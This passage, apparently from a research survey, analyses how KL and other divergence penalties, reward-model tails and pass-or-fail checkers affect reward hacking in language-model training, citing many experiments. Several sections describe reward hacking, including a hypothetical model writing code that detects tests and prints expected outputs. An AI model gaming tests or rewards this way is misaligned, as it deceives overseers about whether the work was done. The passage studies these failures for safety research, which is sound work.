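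Tan and colleagues also constructed a reward that penalizes confident errors without limit but never favors a deliberately wrong answer. With a stated confidence of c, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). The incentive to answer wrongly on purpose comes from the log score's other extreme, the unlimited penalty for a right answer stated with very low confidence, which this reward lacks. A developer worried about rare confident errors can therefore keep the severe penalty for them. In one experiment on a set of hard mathematics problems, however, accuracy on the easiest group was 33% with the new reward, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone. The incentives don't explain this difference.

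Another solution is to train only the model's stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model answer trivia questions and then state its confidence, and they applied a clipped log reward only to the confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical questions that the model hadn't trained on, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but on common-sense questions it didn't improve.

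This reward is still insensitive to rare errors, because the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 and the score is clipped at 0.001. A model maximizes the reward by giving 10 whenever its chance of being right is above 97.8%, so an answer that is wrong one time in fifty gets the same stated confidence as one that is wrong one time in a million.

Neither the log score nor the Brier score is consistently better for training when the score can't affect the answers. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether a finished answer was right, using either cross-entropy (the log score) or Brier. The two were nearly equal on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, cross-entropy had the better Brier score after training on HotpotQA (0.27 against 0.32) but the worse one after training on mathematics (0.34 against 0.28). *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) combines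 the two losses for a model that chooses between options, and notes that Brier limits the penalty for rare confident errors.

### Brier and cross-entropy across checkpoints

Brier-based evaluation has one practical advantage that the log score can't match: it works for models that produce text without revealing its probability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed such a measure because their models generate several tokens at once from a continuous vector. Let P be the model's distribution and y the text that actually follows. They write the Brier score as a reward, 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², and estimate it from two independent samples x₁ and x₂:

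1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂}

Each of the first two terms averages to P(y), and the third averages to the chance that two samples coincide, which is Σ P(x)². The log score has no such estimator, because the average of any quantity computed from a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in the probabilities, and the logarithm isn't a polynomial.

Their measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of this score for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, multiplied by 100. To check it, Shao and colleagues computed BrierLM and cross-entropy for conventional language models at many points in training. The correlation between the two was −0.966 and the rank correlation was −0.991. The negative sign indicates agreement because higher BrierLM and lower cross-entropy are both better.

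This is strong evidence that BrierLM can track the overall progress of similar models, but weak evidence about rare text, because a model early in training is worse at both common and rare tokens, and any sensible score will improve as it trains. When models differ only on rare tokens, their cross-entropies can be far apart while their Brier scores are nearly equal. Suppose 1,000 rare tokens each have a true probability of one in 10,000. A model that assigns half of them a probability of one in 100 million and doubles the probability of the rest has a cross-entropy 0.43 nats above the best possible, but its single-token Brier score is only 0.00001 worse.

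## Experiments: training policies with different regularizers

Replacing one divergence with another in the training objective usually changes the strength of the penalty as well as its shape. In the toy case of the plain and the flattering answer, the best policy under reverse KL at β = 1 gives the flattering answer 60% of the time. Forward KL gives the same policy at β = 2.03, and chi-squared at β = 0.042. With only two answers, then, changing β can produce any policy that changing the divergence can. The shape matters when a single β applies to many answers with different rewards and reference probabilities. To isolate the effect of the shape, an experiment must tune β separately for each divergence.

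### Rényi penalties and artificial heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested whether higher Rényi orders protect a policy from heavy-tailed rewards. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on example dialogues and then trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A reward model with half a billion parameters supplied the proxy reward. Every ten steps, a stronger reward model scored the policy's answers to 128 held-out prompts. They call this score the gold reward, although it comes from a model rather than human judges.

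Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy. They standardized the proxy reward and raised its absolute value to a power κ, keeping its sign. With κ = 8, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers stays the same, but a tail like the normal distribution's (θ = 2) becomes a very heavy one (θ = 0.25).

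With κ at 6, 8 or 10, the KL-trained policy's proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while its gold reward rose and then collapsed. With regularizers of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then leveled off.

All these runs used β = 1, so the higher orders also had stricter penalties. The table compares the penalties for two changes to a policy. The second change, the worked example from the theory of heavy-tailed rewards, raises the probability of some answers from one in 100 million under the reference policy to one in a thousand.

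| Change | KL | Order 2 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common answer goes from 50% to 60% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| Extreme answers go from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 4.6 | 10.7 |

The second row shows the protection that the theory predicts. But the first row shows that the penalty for a harmless change is also about twice as large at order 2 and six times as large at order 10. KL runs with β at 2 and 6 would have helped show whether a stronger KL penalty also prevents the collapse.

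The collapse was also a different failure from the theorem's catastrophic Goodhart, in which reward goes to infinity while KL shrinks toward zero. In the experiment, the gold reward fell as the divergence grew, which is ordinary over-optimization of a flawed proxy. With eight prompts per step and four answers per prompt, a full run samples at most 48,000 answers, too few to find the one-in-100-million answers that the theorem's policies exploit.

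GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which further complicates the result. With four answers, no advantage can exceed about 1.7, however extreme the reward. If the four rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the second-best answer has an advantage of +0.45 before the power transform and −0.52 after it with κ = 8. In a standard implementation, the transform therefore mainly trains the policy to imitate only the top answer in each group.

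As a check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the power transform with heavy-tailed random noise added to the reward. The gold reward again rose and leveled off, but the orders they list for this test start at 2, so there is no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages to zero for every answer, so there are no reliably overrated answers for the policy to exploit.

A more realistic test used a reward model with a known weakness that lets nonsensical text earn very high scores. Under KL, the score from this model kept rising, while the score from an unrelated reward model rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, the unrelated model's score approached a plateau. The extreme rewards came from the reward model itself, so the result doesn't depend on an artificial transform, but β was again 1 throughout.

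### Chi-squared on answers and on visited states

Huang and colleagues compared χPO, their chi-squared variant of DPO, with plain DPO on TL;DR, a standard Reddit summarization task. Wu and colleagues cite the work as showing that χPO's mixed penalty reduces over-optimization and is more robust than reverse KL.

At the same β, χPO penalizes changes from the reference policy more strongly than DPO does. Its penalty is KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. For small changes the two parts are about equal, so χPO's penalty is about twice DPO's, and the gap is wider for large changes. If one answer's reward is 5β higher than that of another answer whose density ratio is 1, DPO makes the better answer 148 times as likely as under the reference, while χPO makes it 4.5 times as likely. Doubling β for DPO reduces its factor from 148 to 12, so much of the difference comes from the strength of the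 penalty and the rest from its shape.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests the chi-squared divergence in simulated environments designed to study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward at the expense of the true one. The paper changes both the divergence and what the penalty compares. Its penalty compares how often two policies visit each state, a distribution called the occupancy measure, while the usual penalty compares the actions they take in each state.

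The divergence between two policies' actions can differ greatly from the divergence between the states they visit. Suppose the reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. The reverse KL is only 0.005 per step. But after 10,000 steps, the new policy is about 1,000 places to the right of the start, while the reference is usually within 200 places of it, so the divergence between their positions is very large. An agent can also change many of its actions and still visit the same states, in which case a penalty on actions restricts it unnecessarily.

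Penalizing visited states gave better true performance than penalizing actions in all the environments. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. Chi-squared tended to be less sensitive to the penalty's weight and often gave a higher true reward. So when chi-squared on states beats KL on actions, the improvement seems to come more from penalizing states than from using chi-squared.

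The method estimates the divergence with a network trained to distinguish the two policies' states, so it can't account for a dangerous state that neither policy has reached during training. Its guarantee also requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that the method optimizes against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for the wider class of proxies with a similar correlation. And since a chi-squared penalty is large when a policy makes a rare state common, the reference policy has to be fairly capable already.

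### Mode covering and mode seeking

A common slogan is that forward KL covers modes and reverse KL seeks them. A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one of several ways to solve a problem. The slogan comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose we fit a single normal distribution to a target with two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Minimizing forward KL, KL(target || fit), gives a fit centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, which covers both peaks. Minimizing reverse KL, KL(fit || target), gives a fit that covers just one peak, with a divergence of only about ln 2, or 0.69.

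*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) brought the comparison of divergences to preference training by extending DPO to a range of f-divergences. Reverse KL typically gave the best alignment with human preferences but less diverse answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that GRPO and similar methods tend to settle on a single solution in reasoning tasks because of reverse KL.

But when the divergence is a penalty for leaving a reference, the best policy doesn't follow the slogan. Under the general solution for f-divergences, an answer's density ratio depends only on its reward. If a checker gives every right answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, all right answers to a prompt become more likely by the same factor. A solution that was 100 times rarer than another stays 100 times rarer under either direction of KL, at any β. The choice of divergence affects only the total share of right answers,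 shown here for β = 0.1:

| Reference's chance of a right answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 91% | 55% |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 90% | 0.0006% |

In the first row, forward KL keeps 9% wrong answers because it penalizes the policy for dropping anything the reference did, including its mistakes. In the second row, it lets the policy move almost entirely to an answer that the reference hardly ever gave. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) favors forward KL for this reason and argues that reverse KL confines a model to reasoning that the reference already supports. But forward KL also lets the policy move to an answer that the reference gives one time in a million and the reward model overrates.

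GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength, β, and on the scale of rewards relative to reference probabilities. Suppose two good answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 1, the second answer's share is 47.5% under both reverse and forward KL. At β = 0.01, its share is 0.005% under reverse KL and 4.8% under forward KL. A weak penalty therefore favors the better answer heavily in both cases, but much less sharply under forward KL.

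The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), describes a remedy that raises the reward of good answers the reference rarely gives. Under reverse KL, two equally good answers become equally likely if the rarer one gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. For reference probabilities of 10% and 0.1% and β = 0.01, the bonus is only 0.046. In tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, the remedy improved quality and diversity under either direction of KL. The remedy relies on accurate rewards for rare answers, because a rare answer that the reward model overrates gets the same bonus.

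Networks can't represent every policy, which gives the slogan some support. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this limit can cause collapse when β is small. Suppose the best diverse policy that a network can represent is wrong 2% of the time and has a reverse KL of 2 nats from the reference. Another policy always gives the same right answer and has a reverse KL of 9 nats. The first scores 0.98 − 2β and the second 1 − 9β, so the repetitive policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.0029. An ideal policy with many right answers and no wrong ones would score higher than both, but the network can't represent it.

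*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares fine-tuning on examples, which minimizes KL(target || policy), with reinforcement learning, which minimizes KL(policy || target). In the book's illustration, fine-tuning pulls probability away from the old mode to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning moves the new mode and leaves the old one alone. Fine-tuning therefore forgets more of what the model knew before, although the slogan implies it should forget less.

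### Forward against reverse KL in reasoning tasks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report some of the most detailed results in favor of forward KL. They trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem from the original model. If at least six were correct, they penalized forward KL from the original model on that problem, using one of its correct answers. Otherwise, they used no penalty. They compared this method with a reverse KL penalty and with GRPO without a penalty.

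BIRD and Spider are sets of database problems. The training problems came from BIRD, so Spider tests whether the model's skill carries over to other databases. The last column shows the average chance of solving a problem within 8 to 64 attempts, across six sets of mathematics problems. This training included no mathematics.

| Penalty | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
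|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| No penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 60.8% | 69.8% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% |

Forward and reverse KL score almost the same on BIRD. Forward KL scores 5 points higher than reverse KL on Spider's pass@16 and more than 12 points higher on mathematics, where reverse KL does worse than no penalty. So the direction seems to affect how well the model retains abilities outside the training task.

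But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the forward penalty was applied only to selected problems and used only correct answers. Minimizing forward KL on a fixed set of the original model's answers amounts to fine-tuning on them, and Li and colleagues describe it as a "rehearsal mechanism". To separate the effect of direction from that of rehearsal, one would have to restrict the reverse KL penalty to the same problems.

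The results also depended on the penalty's weight and which problems it covered. Li and colleagues tested the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With a weight of 0.01, which they also chose for reverse KL, the trained model had a pass@16 of 68.1% on BIRD and 80.8% on Spider, no better overall than with reverse KL. With a weight of 0.2, these scores rose to 72.4% and 84.1%. Applying the penalty to every problem raised them further, to 76.6% and 90.3%, but cut single-answer accuracy on BIRD from 62.8% to 57.4%. On Spider, changing which problems the penalty covered made a bigger difference than changing the direction of KL.

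Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. The model averaged 70.4% across seven test sets when trained with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL. The whole gap comes from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each edition has 30 problems, and the model trained with forward KL solved five more of the 60. The differences on the other five sets cancel out.

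Two other comparisons also favor forward KL, but they don't measure distance from the original model, so they don't show which direction better keeps a policy near a trusted reference. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) trains a model to behave as it does when given a suggested strategy. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, forward KL averaged 52.1% on four mathematics tests and reverse KL 50.9%, although reverse KL was slightly ahead on AIME. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also finds forward KL clearly better, but its fixed distribution is a rough modification of the current policy. It argues that reverse KL forces the policy to imitate this imperfect distribution closely, while forward KL only stops the policy from discarding tokens that are plausible under it.

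Developers may also be able to preserve variety without switching to forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* corrects the reverse KL penalty to count each token's effect on the KL of later tokens. On mathematics, the corrected penalty kept the model's output more varied than the usual penalties in the loss did, and the policy drifted less.

The labels in these comparisons can also be misleading. A baseline labeled "reverse KL" with k3 in the loss follows the gradient of forward KL, and Tang and Munos use "reverse KL" for the direction called forward here.

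Several results suggest that the strength of a KL penalty matters at least as much as its direction. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. According to its analysis, the penalty is worthwhile when the original model is already capable and harmful when it is weak. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the weight of GRPO's KL penalty to 0.04 delayed training collapse, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken, remove or replace the reverse KL penalty and concludes that they can raise pass@k but often destabilize training, with reward hacking or a lower pass@1.

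Developers can also change the reference. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's past parameters. Together with a better KL estimator, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. However, a policy can stay close to a moving reference throughout training and still end up far from the original model, so a small KL from the reference no longer guarantees that harmful answers remain rare.

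### A Wasserstein penalty between tokens

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, another small open model, to write dialogue under a Wasserstein penalty. They compared its answers with those of a KL-trained model at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. The Wasserstein-trained model had higher win rates against the KL-trained model than models trained with the f-divergence penalties they tested did.

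For each next token, the method computes the penalty by finding how to turn the policy's distribution into the reference's while moving probability the shortest average distance, given a distance for every pair of tokens. The solution assigns each token a value, and training subtracts β times that value from the reward when the policy picks the token. Suppose the reference nearly always writes "cat", and the distance from "cat" is 0.1 to "kitten" and 1 to "table". Relative to "cat", the values for "kitten" and "table" are about 0.1 and 1. By contrast, if the reference gives "kitten" and "table" a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, a policy that always writes either one has the same KL of 6.9.

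Under the exact Wasserstein distance, the penalties on two tokens can't differ by more than the distance between them. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy is therefore penalized no more than a common one at the same distance, whereas under reverse KL the penalty grows with the logarithm of the token's rarity. In preliminary experiments, Na and colleagues tried a version that estimates the Wasserstein distance with a separate network and found that it restrained the policy too little. Their final method uses a smoothed distance that also rewards the policy for spreading its probability, so the win rates don't measure the effect of token similarity alone.

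The cost reflects similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to harm. "Increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts, so many measures of similarity place them close together, but swapping them in instructions for an insulin pump could kill someone. Swapping "pump" for "device" would usually be harmless. Tokens that are each close to what the reference policy would have produced can also combine into a dangerous answer. Either problem would barely affect win rates in ordinary dialogue.

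### Hellinger and total variation

No one seems to have tested a Hellinger penalty directly in language-model training. The nearest substitute is the α-divergence used by Li and colleagues, a family that ranges between reverse and forward KL. At α = 0.5, under the usual definition, it is a constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. Results at this setting fall between those of reverse and forward KL on Spider and mathematics, but pass@16 on BIRD is below both. Li and colleagues report that a larger α, closer to forward KL, preserves more diversity on every data set. Their mathematics average doesn't fit this pattern, since it falls from 57.9% at α = 0.2 to 56.6% at 0.5, then rises to 58.8% at 0.8. The test also doesn't show how well Hellinger restrains a policy in general, because the penalty applied only to problems that the original model could already solve.

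The theory gives little reason to expect a squared Hellinger penalty to restrain the policy much. In the toy case at β = 1, the best policy under this penalty flatters 99% of the time. As with forward KL, there is no best policy when the reward has no upper limit. A larger β would reduce the flattery, but there would still be no best policy under an unlimited reward.

Total variation is harder to test because the standard methods, DPO and its extensions, don't apply to it. They recover an answer's reward from its density ratio. But as Wu and colleagues' summary of f-divergences shows, the slope of the total variation penalty takes only two values, one for ratios above 1 and one for ratios below it, so the reward can't be recovered from the ratio. *Beyond Reverse KL* leaves total variation to future work. In the toy case, the best policy always flatters if β is below 5 and flatters 1% of the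 time, like the reference, if β is above 5.

### Average quality and rare failures

The outcomes in these experiments are mostly averages, such as reward-model scores, win rates and shares of problems solved. A policy that gives a disastrous answer one time in a thousand loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If an evaluator draws one answer to each of 128 prompts, the number Zhang and colleagues used, there is an 88% chance that none of the answers is disastrous.

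Pass@k depends on rare successes, so a method can raise it by preserving unusual solutions, but the same method may also preserve unusual failures. Li and colleagues' retention test comes closest to measuring lost behavior. In that test, models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85% of the problems that the original model could solve. The test measures lost skill, but a similar one could measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests that it used to refuse. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the exploitable reward model, the distribution of rewards had a heavier upper tail under KL than at order 4, but this gives little information about how much harm the answers would do.

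The experiments support penalizing large density ratios more heavily when a flawed reward can take extreme values, although a stronger KL penalty might achieve some of the same benefit. They don't support a general ranking of forward and reverse KL. Forward KL mostly did better in the reasoning comparisons, but reverse KL gave better alignment with human preferences. The studies also rarely separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effects of its strength, the problems it covers and the distribution it protects. The experiments don't show that any of these penalties makes a rare, serious failure less likely.

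In a direct test, an experimenter could choose specific harmful texts, compute their probabilities under the reference, and train one policy per divergence, with β tuned so that all reach the same average proxy reward. Comparing the texts' probabilities under each policy with those under the reference would show how much each penalty let them grow, so the experimenter would not have to wait for a failure to appear in a sample. The predicted differences are large enough to detect. In the earlier comparison at a matched budget, a one-in-a-million harm could grow to 0.29% under reverse KL and to 0.020% under chi-squared.

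## Observation: the tails of reward models and training runs in use

Common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had to make the rewards heavy-tailed to show a KL penalty failing against them. If that impression is right, current reward models mostly don't pose the danger that the unbounded-reward theorem describes, but few people have measured their tails directly.

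### Reading a Hill plot

The Hill estimator is the standard tool for measuring a power-law tail. It takes the K largest values in a sample and compares each of them with the same cutoff, the value ranked K + 1:

Hill estimate = (1/K) Σ ln(r_i / r_(K+1)), for i from 1 to K

Here r₁ is the largest reward, r₂ the second largest, and so on. If the probability that a reward exceeds t falls like t^(−k), these logarithms average about 1/k. For the reward in the earlier worked example, which exceeds t with probability 1/t², the average would be about 0.5.

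A Hill plot shows the estimate for every choice of K. The estimate is noisy when K is small, with a standard error of about the estimate divided by √K, and biased when K is large, because the calculation then includes ordinary rewards. A power-law tail produces a level stretch in between, at a height of 1/k. A light tail produces no such stretch, and the estimate falls toward zero as K shrinks.

The estimate can fall slowly enough to mislead. In a sample of 30,000 from an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, it is about 0.24 for the top 1,000 values, 0.15 for the top 100 and 0.11 for the top 10. The estimate also depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 10 to every value in the sample lowers the estimate for the top 100 from 0.15 to about 0.06 without changing the tail's shape.

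### Two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which both did reasonably well on RewardBench, a common test of such models. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They list Llama as the second scorer of the random sequences in their description, but refer to Starling in their plots and results.

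Besides Hill plots, they used probability plots, which graph the sorted rewards against the values expected from a chosen distribution. The points form a straight line if the distribution fits. When the chosen distribution is exponential, a heavy tail curves upward increasingly steeply, and a tail lighter than exponential bends downward.

| Texts | Reward model | What the plots show |
|---|---|---|
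| Random tokens | OpenAssistant 1.4B | Close to normal |
| Random tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | Heavier than normal; exponential plot fits a light or a heavy tail; Hill estimate near 0.20 for the higher values, unsteady for the lower ones |
| Written by Llama | Starling 7B-alpha | Close to normal with a left skew; exponential plot bends downward; no level stretch in the Hill plot |

The middle row's Hill estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because an exponential sample of the same size also gives 0.20 when the estimate uses around the top 470 values. If the tail were a power law, 0.20 would mean an index of 5. A KL penalty would then fail in theory, while a chi-squared penalty would limit the reward. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the last row because training starts from a language model, whose answers look nothing like random tokens.

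### The price of the best input found

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used an optimization method from jailbreak research to search for high-reward token sequences. The best sequence had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama.

Suppose a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and outputs this sequence the other 1%. Its reverse KL from Llama is about

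0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

The average reward barely changes. The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, but the numbers in its formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), give 0.019. The reported gain matches a base reward of −0.3329, so the formula probably omits a minus sign. Either gain is small for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A policy that sampled only from the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's answers by reward would have the same KL divergence, and its average reward would be 4.9 standard deviations above the mean if rewards were normal.

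This calculation covers a single, very improbable sequence. Its log-probability is about −10.1 per token, close to the −10.4 expected from picking tokens at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. If the reference already used a trick in one answer in a million, raising its frequency to the same 1% would add only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find a heavier tail. Later work, which Zhang and colleagues build on, found inputs that current reward models score abnormally high.

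The measurements have other limits. Both reward models are from 2024 or earlier. A sample of 16,000 can easily miss any kind of text rarer than about one in 5,000. The plots show the reward, whereas the theorems about utility depend on the error in the reward. A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error, although heavy tails in error and utility could in principle cancel.

### Newer reward models

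Most of the more recent measurements show light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, completed each 5,000 times with a small Llama model, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the reward distribution had an irregular shape, but on a logarithmic scale the upper tail followed a parabola, as a normal distribution's does. Quantile plots and a goodness-of-fit analysis also supported a normal tail. Li, Qian and Mou use this regularity to predict from a small sample how well best-of-N will do, which works only if the same curve continues beyond the data.

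Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, appear to disagree because they measure a different kind of tail. They computed Hill estimates for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the estimator to the gap below 1, so a "heavy" tail means that many answers score near the maximum. Their results therefore don't apply to unbounded rewards. They also use only the top √N answers, or 32 of 1,024, which puts the standard error at roughly a fifth of the estimate, and they warn that the estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers.

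Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, come closer than the work above to settling whether high-scoring answers are good, because they separate right answers from wrong ones. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Across three sets of results, each covering all six models, right answers had the higher average reward in all 18 comparisons, but wrong answers had the higher variance in 16 of them.

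That combination can cause reward hacking even when the tails are normal. On grade-school mathematics problems, one Skywork model's rewards had a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2 for right answers, and a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5 for wrong ones. If both distributions were normal, the highest reward for a wrong answer would match the highest for a right one at around 125 samples. Under the same assumption, the exponentially tilted policy that results from a KL penalty would raise the share of right answers if β were above 0.68 and lower it if β were below. At β = 0.5, the odds of a wrong answer would be 16 times the odds under the reference policy.

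The normal approximation probably exaggerates the danger here. Both distributions have a long left tail, which means much of the extra variance comes from wrong answers with very low scores, which no selection method would pick. Still, accuracy can fall on some problems while overall accuracy improves. With the same reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% for best-of-32 to 39.5% for best-of-8,192, but accuracy on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

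*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether the four answers a reward model scores highest, out of 32 per prompt, are right more often than the average answer. They were in 59 of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks. The six failures were all on MBPP+, the set of short programming problems. On that set, the answer a Starling model scored highest out of 32 was right 16.5 percentage points less often than an answer picked at random. This Starling model was the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues had measured.

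The spread of the scores in the tail poorly predicted which combinations would fail. Its area under the ROC curve for predicting where limiting N would help was 0.355, where 0.5 is guessing. The check on the top four answers reached 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972. So although a Hill plot of rewards can show whether the unbounded-reward theorem is relevant, it can't show whether a reward model is safe to optimize.

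Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite sample can rule out a failure among even higher-scoring answers. If two reward models differ only on the top fraction δ of answers, their best-of-N accuracies differ by at most Nδ. A defect confined to the top one in 100,000 answers therefore changes the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 0.03 percentage points. A policy that always answers from that fraction has a reverse KL of 11.5 nats, which is lower than that of the policy with the 1% trick.

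### Pass-or-fail rewards

Much reasoning training no longer uses a reward model. Instead, a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on the model's code, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This reward can't have a heavy tail, and its average can't exceed 1. The constant Z is at most e^(1/β), so a best policy exists for every β.

However, a rare answer can become common even when the reward is bounded. In the exponential reweighting that Hsu and colleagues also use for selecting answers, a pass multiplies an answer's weight by e^(1/β) relative to a fail. Suppose the reference policy can't solve a programming task but, one time in a million, writes code that detects the tests and prints the expected output. The best policy writes such code 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1, the same rate as for the one-in-a-million right answer in the earlier comparison of penalties,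 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

By contrast, the exactly optimal policy rarely cheats if the reference can solve the task. When 10% of the reference's answers are honest solutions, the cheat stays 100,000 times rarer than those solutions, because the penalty preserves the proportions among passing answers. The optimal policy therefore cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for the reference to solve honestly. Removing unsolvable tasks from the training set may do more to prevent cheating than a modest change in β.

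Training can also reinforce a cheat only after sampling it. A run that samples 50,000 answers will probably never produce a one-in-a-million cheat, but a run that samples eight million should produce several. Standard GRPO then reinforces them strongly because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 passes, it gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each passing answer when half the group passes.

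### What developers do with the KL penalty

Several published recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalty suits training on human preferences, where the model should stay near its starting point, but that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Mistral AI reports in *Magistral* (2025) that the policy drifted far even with the penalty, and that computing the KL didn't justify keeping a second model in memory. The Allen Institute for AI left the penalty out of *Olmo 3* (2025) and reported that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

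According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek kept the KL penalty, with a weight β of 0.001, and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Taken at face value, this β lets a passing answer become e^1000 times as likely relative to a failing one, which is practically no limit. Replacing the reference lets the policy move even further from the original model. For its later V3.2 model, DeepSeek varied the strength of the penalty by domain and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

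Developers who drop the penalty usually still clip the updates. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. A token stops contributing to the gradient once ρ rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. The token then no longer pushes ρ further in that update, although changes to other tokens' probabilities can still move ρ past the limit.

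Clipping resembles a cap on the density ratio relative to the previous policy, so the limit resets with each new batch of answers. If a token's probability grows by 20% per batch, it can go from one in a million to 50% in 72 batches. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, because under the old limit a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% at a time, which held back rare but useful reasoning steps. The higher limit speeds up rare harmful tokens just as much, reducing the 72 batches to 54.

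These reports' reasons for dropping the KL penalty are performance, cost and stability, which are reasonable for tasks with a reliable checker. But without the penalty, a low rate of harmful answers under the reference does not bound the rate after training. The earlier table of allowed harm showed that the bound was already weak with a KL penalty, so dropping a penalty of 0.001 probably gives up little protection.

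### Measured KL and reward hacking

The idea that KL signals over-optimization owes much to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judge, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the reverse KL, the change in gold score closely followed

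best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the second, it returns to the start at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxy models allowed more optimization before the decline.

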